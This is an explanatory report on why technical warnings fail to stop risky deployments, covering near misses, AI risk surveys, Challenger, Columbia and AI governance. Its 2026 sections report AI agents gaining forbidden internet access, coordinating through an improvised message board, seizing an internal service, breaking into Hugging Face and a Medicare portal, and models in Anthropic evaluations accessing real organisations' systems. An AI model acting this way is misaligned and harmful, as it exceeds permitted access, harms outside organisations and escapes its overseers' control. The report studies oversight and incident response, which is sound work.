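In further experiments, participants had to decide whether to take a risk themselves, such as driving a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew about earlier near misses took the risk more often. They could repeat the stated probability of failure, but the danger felt smaller to them.

This evidence applies more directly than the rest because people in a high-risk organisation took part. However, they were judging a written story, not deciding about their own project as executives. The same error has occurred in real cases at NASA, including the flights before the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

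The triage tool could produce many near misses that nobody counts. Suppose it ranks ten seriously ill patients near the bottom of the list, and each time there is a 90% chance that a passing nurse notices in time. The chance that all ten escape harm is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they do, the chief medical officer might read "no incidents" in the monthly report and be more willing to extend the tool to a second hospital. The report should count all ten dangerous rankings, whether or not patients were harmed.

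The way staff describe a near miss also matters. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared reactions to near misses in settings such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw the event as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost happened. "A nurse found the patient by chance, four minutes before cardiac arrest" is therefore a better entry in the report than "no harm resulted".

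### Interviews with people who work on AI

For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues interviewed 11 people who worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, nearly all in social security. Public-sector algorithms are a sensitive subject in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and the government resigned over it in 2021. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered who did what, who lacked which skills, and where communication broke down.

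Policy-makers and users often lacked the technical skills to interpret a system's limitations and uncertainty. They relied on developers to make decisions about fairness, such as which facts about a person an algorithm should use to predict fraud. The developers acted as advisers, sometimes without the knowledge of social policy that the role required.

Information also failed to reach developers. One interviewee complained that it was hard to get a focused answer about how people were going to use the model. A developer who doesn't know that can't easily tell which limitations matter. An approver may receive a vague account of a tool's weaknesses partly because she never described the decision she wanted to use it for.

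Dankloff and colleagues describe their interviewees as managers, developers and advisers, several of whom were also researchers. None had the job title of policy-maker, so the finding about policy-makers' skills may partly reflect their colleagues' opinion of them. Eleven interviews can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. Still, the five managers, three of whom had no technical background, resemble managers who approve AI deployment more closely than readers of climate information do.

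For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, which is based on his master's thesis, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts in deploying AI. He found that people who experience an AI system's limitations first-hand form more realistic expectations of it and also trust it more, especially if they can compare notes with colleagues. That is plausible, since someone who has watched a tool fail on a certain kind of case knows where not to use it. But the seven experts were describing what they had seen in organisations, and nobody measured expectations before and after. Higher trust is also not always a good sign, because the near-miss experiments suggest that someone who has used a flawed tool for months without visible harm will trust it more too.

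### How well do British financial firms understand their AI?

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey, conducted with the FCA, that asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 34% said they understood it completely and 46% said they understood it only partially. The main reason for partial understanding was that firms had bought systems from other companies.

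A claim of complete understanding was more reasonable in 2024 than it would be now. The most common type of model that year was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. A bank's analysts can examine these models far more easily than a large language model. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most generative AI, accounted for only 17% of uses. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of firms' AI systems in the next edition of the survey.

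The Bank and the FCA published that edition on 26 October 2026. More firms took part, the questions changed, and most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so a difference between the two columns below may not reflect a trend.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Understanding | 34% complete, 46% partial | 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, 24% for systems from other companies |
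| Share of AI from other companies | 33% of uses | 39% of systems, and 53% of the most important ones |
| Accountability | 84% had an accountable person for their AI framework; 72% held executive leadership accountable for AI uses | Typically business leaders and executive management |

In 2024 firms rated their understanding of all their AI together, while in 2026 they reported what they relied on for each kind of system, so the 34% and 77% in the third row don't show that understanding rose. The 84% that appears in both editions isn't comparable either, because it was the share of firms with an accountable person in 2024 and the share with a central forum for AI governance or model risk in 2026.

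The most worrying finding is that 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts for the most important systems they bought. About a third of firms' most important AI uses came from other companies in 2024, and more than half of such systems did in 2026. Even allowing for changes to the survey, firms seem to understand bought systems least, and they increasingly use them for their most consequential work. Lewis Silkin asks how much of a vendor's model a firm realistically needs to see to satisfy its regulators. Even a firm that can't look inside the model can test it on its own customers.

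Neither survey shows how much any senior manager understands, because each response is for the firm as a whole. A firm can truthfully claim a complete understanding if two people in its data team have one, even if the accountable manager knows far less. In 2024 most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies, and 64% of firms included developers and data science teams among them. A regulator who relied on the surveys could learn that a bank has both experts and accountable people, but not whether the experts talk to the accountable people.

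FT Longitude, with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries about their attitudes, not their understanding of risk information. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63% would use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better than one they could explain. This could be sensible if the bank tests the model thoroughly, but the survey did not cover what testing the leaders would want first. At 92% of the banks, at least one language model had been developed or was running outside formal governance. Approvers at those banks may never have received risk information about these models, in which case better documents would not have helped them. SAS sells risk and compliance software, so it benefits if banks worry about such gaps.

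### Training or advisers?

A hospital that doubts whether its chief medical officer understands AI risk could teach her more about AI or give her a skilled adviser who is independent of the project. None of these studies compares the two, so the evidence for either is indirect.

Training would probably help a chief medical officer most if it taught her to read evidence. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants said their usual way of checking models would not be sustainable as generative AI spread, because it relied on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Some wanted to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. If specialists are moving away from a model's inner workings, teaching a chief medical officer how neural networks work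 is a poor use of her time. She would learn more by practising how to turn a failure rate into a number of patients, or how to find out who is missing from a sample.

She could also spend an hour using the tool, as Übellacker's findings suggest. Her analysts should choose the cases, including patients for whom the tool fails. If the supplier chose them, she would see an impressive demonstration and become more confident in the tool without knowing any more about it.

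Training has limits, however. Knowing a great deal about spacecraft didn't stop NASA staff in the experiment from mistaking luck for good management, although nobody had warned them about that error. Managers also approve many kinds of system, and what they learn about one may not apply to the next.

An adviser can specialise, and can read the hundred pages behind the summary. The FCA already expects senior managers to seek expertise where they need it. But the Dutch officials' advisers were often the developers of the system. A developer can explain the tool better than anyone, but has a stake in the decision. The chief medical officer's adviser should therefore report to her, and someone outside the project should decide the adviser's pay and promotion. It would also help if the adviser had once built such tools, because Thompson sees a tension between an overseer's independence and knowledge.

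Such people are scarce. Participants in the Bank's roundtables reported that the risk staff who check other departments' work were cautious about AI, which could delay its use. One possible reason was a shortage of AI skills. Participants disagreed about whether the staff were too cautious. An adviser with no stake in a project also loses nothing if it never happens, so she may find it easier to recommend delay than to defend an approval. The manager should ask her what harm the delay would do, as well as what could go wrong with the tool.

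For decisions with serious consequences, the adviser is probably a better investment than a short course, because the gaps that mattered in the triage case were in the details of a sample. A course might have prompted the chief medical officer to ask about them, but an adviser could have found them without being asked. The manager still needs enough training to question the adviser, or she will simply depend on a different expert. A small hospital that can't afford its own adviser could share one with its neighbours.

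Either way, the hospital can easily check whether the manager has understood. Before she signs, the adviser could ask her, without letting her look at the paper, how many dangerous mistakes the tool might make in a year. Based on the 300 tests, a good answer would be "up to about 380 among the 38,000 patients with earlier records, and nobody knows for the other 2,000". If she answers "very few", the analysts should rewrite the paper.

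National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA has criticised some firms for assuming that their AI's outputs were clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood them. Firms should also test whether senior managers understand the board papers they receive.

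## How have technical warnings failed to change decisions?

An approver can understand every warning she receives and still make a disastrous decision if the warning that mattered never reached her. Accident inquiries and companies' own accounts show four ways for a warning to fail: nobody notices it, somebody notices it but doesn't understand what it means, somebody understands it but doesn't pass it on, or a person with authority hears it and goes ahead anyway. The right remedy depends on which of these happened, since a better reporting line won't help when the manager has already heard the objection.

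### Challenger's seals before January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber-like O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned the people involved and concluded that the decision to launch was flawed.

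NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified in writing that they were ready. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who ran the booster project, reviewed them next. The two levels above Marshall were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of spaceflight at NASA headquarters.

Engineers had found on several earlier shuttle flights that hot gas had damaged or slipped past the O-rings, but this information lost detail as it passed up to senior managers. After a cold launch in January 1985, Thiokol wrote in an 18-page analysis that low temperature made leaks more likely, but judged the risk acceptable. The Presidential Commission found that by the top-level review in February, the 18 pages had become a single chart that did not mention temperature.

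That summer Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until a problem is under control. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. In December a Thiokol engineer proposed closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, although his team was still trying to fix it. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff then recorded the problem as closed, so the system did not flag it for Challenger's launch review. Mulloy called the closure an error. He testified that he had told everyone about the seals, but the commission found no mention of the problem in several inches of paper from the review.

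### The night before the launch

On 27 January Thiokol's engineers learned that the next morning would be below freezing and raised their concerns in a conference call with Marshall that afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested telling Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but heard only questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

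In a second call that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might delay the launch until April. Someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he said he couldn't.

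Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch with sketches and photographs until they saw they were not persuading anyone. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol described the cold as a concern but the data as inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

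Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening his team was trying to prove that they weren't, and it couldn't. Nobody could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out at the hearings that five joints held even on the fatal flight, so an engineer who had "proved" that all the joints would fail would have been wrong. The engineers had good evidence of an unusual risk, and that should have been enough to delay the launch.

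The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him.

### What the launch officials never heard

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the seals a matter for his own level, which had resolved it without breaking any launch rule. At five in the morning, he and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the discussion had settled it. They showed him a fax of Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch. Lucas did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because Reinartz was the one who reported to Aldrich.

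Thiokol's managers overruled the warning, and Marshall's managers failed to pass it on. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. Thomas added that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The report that reached Lucas was narrowly accurate, because Thiokol had changed its recommendation. But Lucas could not learn from the signed form recommending launch that most of the company's engineers still disagreed, and he did not ask for more detail, much as TSB's board accepted its chief information officer's assurance.

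Another warning that morning did reach Aldrich, but in a weaker form than intended. Ice had formed all over the launch pad. Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division of Rockwell, which built the orbiter, wanted NASA to understand that launching was unsafe. His colleagues at the launch site told Aldrich's meeting that Rockwell could not assure NASA that launching was safe. Aldrich understood them to mean a small additional risk that nobody could quantify, and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but also criticised NASA's response to it. The Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (February 1986) quoted a complaint that many people had in effect voted "maybe", when the process should have made them take a stand and recorded their positions.

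### Did the engineers' charts hide the danger?

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, argued that Thiokol's engineers had the right theory but presented it disastrously. They sent NASA 13 charts, none of which compared temperature with O-ring damage across all earlier flights. With the right graph, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* also argues that one slide would have saved the astronauts, because it would have stayed persuasive as each manager passed it to the next.

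The commission made the comparison after the accident:

| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

The four coldest flights were all among the seven with problems. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that would be about one in 300. But the managers had compared only the seven problem flights with one another, and those ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Most of the evidence that cold mattered came from the 17 flights without problems.

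Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, reply that Tufte misjudged what the engineers knew. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply is specific. The engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights. These were hard to work out, because a joint that has stood in the cold for days can be much colder than the air at launch. Boisjoly had requested launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received none. Robison and colleagues add that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. It also scores total damage to the rings, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all.

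NASA's decision in August 1985 to keep flying while Thiokol redesigned the joint also limited the engineers. They believed no shuttle should fly until somebody had found and fixed the fault, but they had already lost that argument. They therefore had to name a minimum temperature for launch, and 53°F was the lowest they had experience with.

This reply suggests that the engineers deserve little of the blame, but the missing analysis is still just as important. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol assembled the temperatures, though somebody could have. It is harder to say whether a complete graph would have stopped the launch. Marshall's main counter-argument that night was that a flight at 75°F had leaked too, and a comparison across all flights would have answered it. But the seals had also held in ground tests at 47°F to 50°F, and Mulloy cited two laboratory tests at 30°F, so a manager who wanted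 to launch would still have had evidence to cite.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people at NASA and Thiokol did not knowingly break safety rules. Each time they found O-ring damage from an earlier flight, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and used it as the standard for judging later damage. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The commission's evidence fits her account well. NASA had originally expected no O-ring erosion, but reviewers later dismissed erosion as "within the data base" of previous flights. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, and the near-miss experiments with NASA staff found that they reasoned similarly.

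The commission judged the managers more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it concluded that they had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The difference matters for accountability because the threat of punishment may deter a manager from hiding a danger but has little effect on one who sincerely no longer sees it. Vaughan's idea explains the years before the launch better than the night before it, when engineers saw a danger and said so. For that night, she emphasised that it was NASA's culture to expect numbers, so Boisjoly's admission that he had none counted against him.

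### Columbia's briefing slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, assessed whether the foam could have pierced the shuttle's heat protection. According to the heading of their most important slide, test data indicated "conservatism", meaning their method tended to overestimate damage. Near the bottom, in smaller type, the slide listed the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches and the test pieces' volume as 3. The foam was 640 times larger than anything tested, so the tests did not justify the reassuring heading.

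Columbia broke up during its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used Tufte's analysis of the slide in its 2003 report and wrote that a senior manager might easily read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation".

Boeing's warning failed mainly because its readers did not understand it, and the engineers who wrote it may not have fully understood it either. They presented a comforting conclusion along with the fact that undermined it, whereas Thiokol's engineers had recommended against a launch. A clearer slide might not have been enough. Managers also did not pursue engineers' requests for photographs of the wing in orbit. The investigators found that the engineers were required to prove the shuttle was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been 17 years earlier. Foam had come off on most earlier flights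 without destroying a shuttle, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

### Bing's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine with some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said that the board learned of the test through reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

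Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4. It said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. The two sides came to agree that the tests began without the board's approval, but they still disagreed about whether the board did its job afterwards.

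OpenAI's directors apparently did not know about the breach either. In her biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that the independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor. The director was leaving a six-hour board meeting at which the company's leaders had not mentioned the breach.

Microsoft began the test before the people who might have objected had reviewed it, so no engineer's objection is known to have been overruled. Skipping a review can prevent a warning from being given at all. The directors also couldn't ask why the review had been skipped until somebody happened to tell one of them.

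### What OpenAI's staff knew in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the 16 July entry comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

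| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Training and evaluations continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
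| 5–6 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, made repairs and told its supplier |
| 7 July | The leaders of incident response did not yet appreciate the message board | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask if it was affected |
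| 19–20 July | Staff investigated suspicious activity and connected it with the attack | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI knew that its own models were involved | It told the public |

In September, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on an incident involving OpenAI. According to the summary in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, about eight weeks later.

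The May warning therefore failed because it was not understood. The warnings of June and early July are harder to classify. The on-call staff knew about the message board and could have recommended stopping the evaluation, so they made a decision, though perhaps without knowing what their colleagues had seen in May. A week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although at least two groups of staff had noticed it by then. The responders repaired the faults they found, and the evaluations resumed the next day. Nobody had presented the three episodes together to anyone with the authority to keep the evaluations closed.

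OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls this a careful verdict. OpenAI said a separate review of how it responds to such incidents was still under way. It also commissioned an outside analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period began on the day the evaluations resumed, after staff had already received all three earlier warnings. METR and Redwood could establish how the agents behaved, but their brief did not cover why the May observation went no further. The Challenger commission, by contrast, could trace how warnings had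 travelled by asking each manager whom he had told.

News of another incident took longer to reach the people affected. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't notice until August, and it reported the incident to the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out. It may have spent some of that time checking the facts, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

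Outsiders may have no legal right to learn about serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them, but according to The Next Web, this duty begins once a model is on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never released.

Anthropic's records contained similar evidence that nobody had looked for. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

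### Where each warning stopped

| Case | Not noticed | Not understood | Not passed on | Overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The pattern across all flights | Years of O-ring damage | Thiokol's objection, to Aldrich and Moore | The engineers, by Thiokol's managers |
| Columbia | | The limits of the tests | | Requests for photographs, which managers did not pursue |
| Bing in India | Risks a review might have found | | The missing approval, to OpenAI's directors | Disputed |
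| Hugging Face | | The traffic in May | The message board, to incident leaders | Possibly in June, when the evaluation continued |
| Medicare portal | The access, until August | | The news, until 10 September | |

In most of these failures, someone lower down decided in good faith that a matter was settled or too minor to report. Mulloy thought the seals were a matter for his level of management, and OpenAI's on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue. Only in the Challenger case did managers clearly overrule an engineer, and even there the officials at the top never heard his objections. A chief executive's promise to listen to dissent would therefore have prevented few of these failures.

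The cases also rest on different kinds of evidence, which limits the comparison. A commission with access to witnesses and documents reconstructed the Challenger launch decision, whereas much of the Hugging Face timeline comes from the company whose conduct is in question. The Bing case rests on press interviews and a biography. The blank cells in the table may therefore reflect a lack of investigation rather than good management.

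### What disasters can't show

All these cases are well known because something went wrong. Suppose managers at many companies overrule 50 technical objections, and three of the decisions end in a serious accident. Each inquiry will find an engineer who gave a warning, and readers who don't hear about the 47 decisions that ended without an accident may conclude that managers should never overrule a warning.

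That doesn't show the managers were right, since a 6% chance of a serious accident may be far too high. To tell whether the objections were informative, we would need to know how often decisions went wrong when nobody objected. If that rate was also 6%, the objections didn't help predict accidents, but if it was 0.1%, decisions that drew an objection were 60 times as likely to go wrong. We can't make this comparison from accident reports, because nobody investigates launches that go well. The reports also leave out warnings that worked, because when a company withholds a model after a bad test, nobody learns what the model would have done.

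The ice on Challenger's launch pad is a rare exception. NASA launched despite Rockwell's doubts about the ice and Thiokol's about the O-rings, and the commission found that the ice did not cause the accident. If the O-rings had held, both warnings would probably have looked like excessive caution. The ice also gives a reason to be careful with the officials' testimony. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts, which is plausible because Thiokol's first recommendation was much clearer than Rockwell's. But Aldrich went ahead with the launch after hearing that morning that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go-ahead.

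Hindsight also makes the right warning easy to pick out. Robison and colleagues argue that a fair judge considers only what people knew or should have known at the time. By that standard, OpenAI's on-call staff might have been careless in June, or they might have made a reasonable judgement about one alert among many. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had handled that month and how many turned out to be harmless.

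## What gives an approval process the power to stop a deployment?

In most of the cases above, the people who saw the danger couldn't stop the work, and word of it never reached anyone who could. Organisations try to fix this with risk departments, formal objections, vetoes, protected reporting channels and outside evaluators, but any of these can become a formality.

### Three lines that share one sample

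Banks and many other large companies divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines model. The first line runs the business and is responsible for its risks. The second, usually the risk and compliance departments, sets limits and questions the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board. Without this division, the people who want a project to go ahead might be the only ones assessing it.

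In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett described how AI developers could adopt the three lines of defense model. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks, and a risk team would oversee them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that internal auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

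Schuett cites critics of the model, one of whom asks whether the lines are "just lines in the sand". The triage hospital already had something like the first two lines, since its analysts tested the tool and its risk reviewers questioned the result. But the reviewers relied on the analysts' sample. Suppose each of three groups would catch 90% of serious flaws. If they check independently, one flaw in 1,000 gets past all three. If the second and third groups read only the first group's summary, they can't catch a flaw it omits, and as many as one in ten could get through.

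Internal audit also tends to examine decisions that managers have already made. An auditor might improve next year's approvals without affecting this one.

### Objections that need a written reply

In an independent challenge, reviewers who don't depend on the project write down their objections, and the accountable manager has to answer each one in writing before she signs. This guards against managers who hear objections and ignore them. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers never had to explain why their engineers were wrong. To answer in writing, they would have had to state why the seals would hold in colder weather than any shuttle had launched in.

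Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. The record should show whether the manager accepted, overrode or ignored each objection. The public version should leave out the challengers' names so that junior staff can object safely.

Even an excellent challenge can change nothing if it arrives late. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the models it had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after mid-July.

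There is some evidence that organisations act on advice they have to answer publicly. Meta must respond to recommendations from its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews what the company removes from its platforms. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, reports that Meta has adopted about 75% of more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. That is the board's own count, and "in part" may cover some very small changes. The board's decisions are binding only on whether a particular post stays up.

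Written replies to objections become a formality when they contain only phrases like "noted" and "we will monitor this". A board can detect this by asking how many decisions changed after an objection. If none changed after 50 objections, either the objections were all poor or nobody was considering them.

### One "no" is enough

Stop authority goes further, because its holder doesn't have to persuade anyone. Before a rocket launch, the flight director asks each station in turn for "go" or "no-go". One no-go holds the launch, and silence doesn't count as a "go". The night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed and took silence for agreement.

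The poll suits dangers that only one specialist can see. Suppose ten people review an unsafe system, and each independently has a 20% chance of noticing the problem. They will stop the system 89% of the time if one objection is enough, but less than 1% of the time if a majority must object.

By the same arithmetic, if each of the ten reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of safe systems, together they will hold up 40% of them. That is tolerable when the delay is a day and a mistake would kill people, but not for every small change to a bank's software. A company should therefore let a single reviewer veto only a short list of serious decisions, and only on the subject she knows.

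A launch poll lets specialists veto a launch at one moment. At Toyota's factories, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop the production line at any time, and nobody may punish her for it. American rules for offshore oil installations give workers a similar power to stop unsafe work. At the triage hospital, the equivalent would be a stop switch that a nurse could use after seeing several strange rankings in an hour.

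Workers may not pull a stop cord if doing so would make the shift miss its targets, even if the policy allows it. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The hospital could test its switch by turning the tool off one morning a month, which would also show whether nurses can still rank patients without it.

### Reaching the board without losing your job

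An engineer who loses an argument with her manager needs another way to reach someone with authority. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and forbids retaliation. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. But a developer can train and release a model within a quarter, so urgent reports need a faster route, such as a direct line to the chair of the board's safety committee.

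It is hard to prove why a company punished someone. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

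Neither outsiders nor the remaining staff can tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even a justified dismissal can make staff afraid to speak if the people who decide on it are the ones the employee was reporting on. A company could reduce the problem by having a board committee review any dismissal of someone who recently raised a safety concern. That would slow some deserved dismissals, but it would give staff a reason to believe the company's explanation.

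### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring evaluators inside the company and give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

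On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access is roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Other evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

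OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations doing narrower work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a warning about her own managers would probably not feel safe raising it there. OpenAI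 replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Who pays an evaluator matters, as well as what the evaluator can access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among what an evaluator needs, including holding no equity in the developer. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, however, was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers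 they assess.

The hardest dispute is over publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

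In an earlier project, separate from the embedded programme, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust.

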